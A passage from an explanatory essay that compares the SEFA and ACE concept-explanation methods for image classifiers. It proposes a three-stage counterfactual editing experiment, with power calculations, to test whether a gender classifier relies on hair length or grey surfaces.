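where $p$ is the share of layers in which the concept scores above random CAVs. The result is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But in 23% and 14% of cases respectively, it was 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers pointed the other way.

Such a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that one of the scores is wrong. *Explaining Explainability* also proves that CAVs in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the calculation between the layers has a very unusual form. The same word therefore stands for somewhat different directions in different layers, and the test doesn't support treating one layer's score as a fact about the whole network.

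### Stable but wrong

Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but it does not reduce an error that is the same every time. For the made-up classifier that uses only hair length, a grey background had a V of 0.90. An estimate from a random sample of 300 photographs would usually fall within about 0.05 of that figure, and one from 30,000 would usually fall within about 0.005. The larger sample makes the result more repeatable, but changing the background still has no effect on the classifier.

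*Explaining Explainability* describes a similar problem with TCAV. A network learned to detect striped triangles from images in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" got high TCAV scores along with "striped" and "triangle", although the task did not depend on colour. This happened because the CAV for red pointed partly in the direction of triangles. New random images from the same collection would contain the same association between red and triangles, so repeating the test would not expose the error.

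The network found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, and the paper concludes that it probably didn't use red. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red could still have raised the logit. Recolouring the triangles would show whether it did.

Deliberately changing the type of comparison images can tell us more than drawing new ones at random. For a skin-cancer classifier, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random comparison images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. The choice of comparison set substantially affected what the CAVs meant, and 30 repetitions with the same type of set would not have shown this.

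### Does the explanation change with the network?

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing trained weights with random ones and recomputing the saliency maps. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. SmoothGrad's maps did change, which is one reason Soilis chose the method for SEFA.

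A method can pass this test and still mark cues that a network ignores, as SmoothGrad did with the hospital tag on knee X-rays.

Weight randomisation is also harder to apply to SEFA as a whole. Random weights would change the predicted classes, so Cramér's V would change even if the maps had no influence on it. A better version of the test would keep the original predictions and replace only the maps. If long hair still scored about as high, the maps would be contributing little to the score.

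ACE's scores matter more than how its clusters look. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from a network with random weights, so ACE might return tidy groups of grey patches even from an untrained network.

Soilis instead compared two trained networks. He applied SEFA to Inception-V3 and VGG16, which were 88% and 80.67% accurate on the photographs of lobsters, sharks and tench. He chose VGG16 because earlier research had found that it focuses on significantly different pixels from Inception-V3. Seven of SEFA's top ten features were the same for both networks.

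| Shared feature | V, Inception-V3 | V, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Tench body | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Shark body | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Grey shark body | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Orange | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Orange lobster claw | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Lobster body | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The remaining three for Inception-V3 were shark wing, grey shark wing and tench head, and for VGG16 they were grey tench body, shark head and grey shark head. Soilis concludes that SEFA picks up what is specific to each network, and he attributes the overlap to the networks' fairly similar accuracy.

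This test could hardly have failed, because differences count as sensitivity to the network and similarities count as a sign that the networks behave alike. The overlap would also be large if SEFA mostly described the animals in the photographs. All seven shared features scored higher for VGG16, the less accurate network, perhaps only because its maps covered more of each animal and annotators therefore recorded the parts more often. A more informative comparison would need two networks known to rely on different things.

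These checks are better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. If a saliency map barely changes when the weights are randomised, or a concept's score changes direction whenever someone draws new random images, we have good reason not to trust it. But a method can pass all the checks and still be wrong. For example, a method that only counts which features accompany each predicted class will give the same answer every time, given enough photographs. It will also agree with any other method that counts the same way, and its answer will change when the weights are randomised, because the predictions change. Yet it would report the grey background as a strong cue for the classifier that uses only hair length.

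## What experiment would decide between SEFA and ACE?

Soilis doubted whether his classifier used hair length, because in some photographs the saliency map highlighted only part of a person's hair. He couldn't tell whether the network responded to the hair's length or the annotators had only assumed it did. An experiment that changes hair and grey surfaces in photographs could settle most of this. The three-stage design below is a proposal and has not been run.

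### Rival predictions

If SEFA is right, shortening a woman's hair should often change the prediction to "male", and lengthening a man's should often change it to "female". If ACE is right, recolouring grey pavement and shirts should change predictions. Both edits could have an effect, since networks often use several cues, or neither might, if the network relies on something else, such as the shape of the shoulders.

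ACE's scores don't imply a direction for the effect of grey, because grey pavement had a TCAV score of 1.0 for women and 0.75 for men. Grey might raise both logits without changing any predictions, so the experiment should record both logits for every image. An effect on the logits would then count in ACE's favour even if the predictions stayed the same.

SEFA's figures for grey are also unclear. Soilis reports that grey appeared in the descriptions for 80% of men and 59% of women, with a V of 0.08. But with two equally common classes, those percentages give a V of about 0.23, above his cut-off of 0.2. One of the figures is probably a misprint. If the percentages are right, SEFA also links grey to the male class, though much more weakly than short hair.

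### What is available

The gender photographs and the code for both methods are public. Balayn's archive has a non-commercial licence, and its listing doesn't mention the trained networks. Without Soilis's original network, a researcher would have to train a new one with his published settings. The new network might behave differently, so the first step would be to run SEFA and ACE on it and check that they still disagree. Soilis used TensorFlow 1.15, an old version of a machine-learning library, so some of the code may need rewriting.

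### Stage one: networks with a known cue

This stage tests both methods on networks whose cues the researchers have planted. They could randomly label the photographs A or B and then edit each image to match its label, as Zhou and colleagues did.

| Network | Long hair | Grey surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Hair cue | All of A, none of B | Half of each class |
| Background cue | Half of each class | All of A, none of B |
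| Both cues | All of A, none of B | All of A, none of B |

Every photograph should go through the image editor, even if the hair is already the right length. Otherwise the network could learn to recognise traces of editing.

Before anyone looks at an explanation, the researchers should swap each cue in new photographs and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues' limits of 85% and 10% would be suitable. This check matters most for the network with both cues, which may have learned only one of them.

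It would also help to train networks on weaker cues. Goyal and colleagues describe a gender classifier trained on photographs in which 95% of women and 5% of men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from one portrait lowered the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. For a classifier trained on photographs in which the shares were 60% and 40%, the same kind of edit had a negligible effect.

Penzel and Denzler (2026) carried out the closest published study, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They trained one network on dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, another on the opposite combination, and a third on photographs without this bias. They gradually darkened the fur or the background in a photograph of a light-furred dog. Darkening the fur changed the predictions of both biased networks but not that of the unbiased one.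 Darkening the background did not change any network's prediction.

Their score for an edit is roughly the average change in the output per step. For the dog's fur, it was about 0.011 for the biased networks and 0.010 for the unbiased one, which hardly distinguished them. The scores differed more across all the dark-furred cats, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. Every effect in the dog photograph was statistically significant, even a background effect of 0.00006. A study of SEFA and ACE should therefore use many photographs and set a minimum size for an effect to count.

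The photographs used for the explanations should contain a misleading correlation, as real ones do. Suppose grey surfaces and long hair are either both present or both absent in 80% of them. For a network that uses only hair, counting what each photograph contains would give grey a V of 0.60. If SEFA also gave grey about 0.60, its saliency maps would add nothing to the count.

Annotators should see the maps from all the networks in random order, without knowing which cues the researchers planted. Other people should name ACE's clusters under the same conditions. Soilis needed three to five hours to annotate 300 photographs, so three networks of each kind would take 27 to 45 hours. Balayn and colleagues' crowdsourced version of the method suggests that outsiders could do this work, although their vocabulary would vary more.

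### Stage two: edits to real photographs

The second stage returns to the original gender classifier. Researchers would change the hair length, the grey surfaces, or both in each photograph. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes earlier work that similarly altered a person's hair length or facial expression and recorded how a gender classifier responded.

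Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, tested two gender classifiers on generated portraits that combined two levels each of hair length, skin tone and gender. The classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, but hair length had a negligible effect for men. This makes SEFA's result more believable, although Soilis's network learned from surveillance photographs rather than portraits. The difference between women and men is also a good reason to analyse them separately.

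At first, shortening the hair in these portraits also made the faces look more masculine. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the edit so it no longer moved the image along the directions for the other attributes. They then asked people to rate all 8,000 images and discarded those that looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,713. Even so, they later found that earrings, which they had not recorded, might have affected the results.

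The gender study needs similar ratings and a control for each edit. The control for hair length would redraw the hair at its original length, and the control for grey surfaces would give them a new texture in the same grey. Each control should alter the same area as its edit, by about the same amount. LPIPS, which measures visual difference using a neural network's activations, could be used to compare the amounts. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) combines LPIPS with a checklist on which a vision-language model marks whether each concept has its intended value. Such a checklist could catch obvious failures before people rate the images.

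In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), people tried to pick the edited face from each of ten pairs and got 5.15 right on average, when guessing would give 5. A network might still detect regularities that people can't see, so the controls are necessary even when the edits look convincing.

Hair length should also vary in several steps. Penzel and Denzler describe a hypothetical age classifier that predicts "older" as brown hair turns grey but "younger" again when it turns fashionably white, so comparing only brown and white hair would miss the effect. The researchers should make all these edits on the larger source photographs before shrinking them to 75 by 75 pixels, because such small crops contain little detail for image editors to work with.

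### How many photographs?

The main comparison is between the share of predictions that change after an edit, $p_1$, and the share that change after its control, $p_2$. Suppose these are 20% and 5%. With different photographs in each group, the number needed per group is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares, 12.5%. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The formula gives about 75 photographs per group, or 88 with a standard correction for small counts. Allowing for three comparisons would raise the figure of 75 to about 100.

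Testing three edits and three controls on separate groups of 75 photographs would take 450 photographs. Making all six versions of every photograph takes fewer. McNemar's test then uses only the photographs in which the edit changes the prediction and the control doesn't, or the reverse. If the changes under the edit and the control are unrelated, the study needs about 78 photographs. If the edit changes the prediction for every photograph where the control does, about 50 are enough. Analysing men and women separately would double either figure.

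Ratings for this many images would be cheap. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected 40 ratings per image at 1.2 cents per rating. At that rate, six versions of 78 photographs would cost about $225.

Finding no effect would also be informative. If an edit changed none of 75 predictions, it would probably change fewer than 4% of predictions overall.

### Stage three: scoring the rankings

The last stage would compare each method's ranking with the measured effects. Before running the methods, the researchers would fix a list of concepts, such as hair length, hair colour, grey surfaces, white surfaces, a visible neck and a bag. Independent raters would then assign each SEFA feature and ACE cluster to an entry on the list, so that neither method would be marked down because people used different words for the same concept, such as "road" and "pavement".

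The researchers would edit each concept on the list, rank the concepts by how large an effect the edit has, and count how many pairs each method puts in the same order. A tie would count as half a correct pair, which matters for ACE because several of its clusters scored exactly 1.0. Six concepts make 15 pairs, and a random ranking gets at least 12 of them right about 7% of the time. A good score on one network would therefore be weak evidence, so the researchers would also need the scores from the networks with planted cues.

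The experiment should score ACE twice, once with its usual TCAV scores and once with the derivative of the difference between the logits. If only the second version did well, ACE's search would have found useful concepts and its usual scoring would be at fault. The experiment should also measure the effect on each class's own logit separately, because ACE and SEFA, as Soilis points out, answer slightly different questions.

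Penzel and Denzler also tested how well explanations predicted whether editing an image would change a network's answer. For the biased networks, their own score was right for 84% and 82% of the images, compared with 68% and 67% for the best saliency method. But they calculated their score from the network's outputs on the edited images, which gave it a large advantage. SEFA and ACE should produce their rankings before anyone measures the effects of the edits.

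### What each outcome would mean

The table covers the edits to the original classifier. An edit has an effect here if it changes clearly more predictions than its control.

| Edits with an effect | SEFA | ACE | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair only | Right about hair | Wrong about what separates the classes, though grey may still move both logits | The disagreement favours SEFA |
| Grey surfaces only | Misled by association or the annotators' wording | Right about grey | The disagreement favours ACE |
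| Each one separately | Found one cue and underrated the other | Found the other cue | They complement each other, and the larger effect should rank higher |
| Only the two together | Found one of two interchangeable cues | Found the other | Either explanation alone is incomplete |
| None | Hair has no support | Grey has no support | Both may have described the photographs more than the network |

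If the controls change as many predictions as the edits, the result could also mean that the editing itself disturbs the network. Researchers should then improve the edits before drawing conclusions about either method.

A win for SEFA on the original classifier would not be enough to recommend it for other networks. Many people would guess that a gender classifier uses hair length, so a method could name that cue without learning much from the network. If SEFA also told the hair networks apart from the background networks, luck would be a much less likely explanation. A method that passed the planted-cue stage but failed on the original classifier might find only strong, simple cues.

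### Results that would remain ambiguous

Redundant cues would be hard to credit to one method. For example, in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a face look older left an age classifier's prediction at "young", but adding grey hair, glasses or both changed it to "old".

The gender study could detect such interactions with the logits. With $d$ for the "female" logit minus the "male" logit, averaged over the photographs, the interaction is

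$$I = d_{\text{both}} - d_{\text{hair}} - d_{\text{grey}} + d_{\text{none}}$$

where each subscript names what the researchers edited. If the effects simply add up, $I$ is zero. Suppose $d$ is +1 before the edits and after either edit alone, but −1 after both. Then $I$ is −2, which reveals that the cues can replace each other. If either edit alone is enough to bring $d$ down to −1, $I$ is +2, because the network needs both cues. In neither case does the calculation show how much credit SEFA should get for hair and ACE for grey.

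Some edits also change more than one cue. Shortening someone's hair often exposes the neck and ears, which Soilis found weakly associated with men (V = 0.21 and 0.24). A changed prediction might then be due to the neck rather than the length of the hair. Covering the neck with a scarf without changing the hair would help to separate the two effects, but only if a scarf is not a cue for one of the classes.
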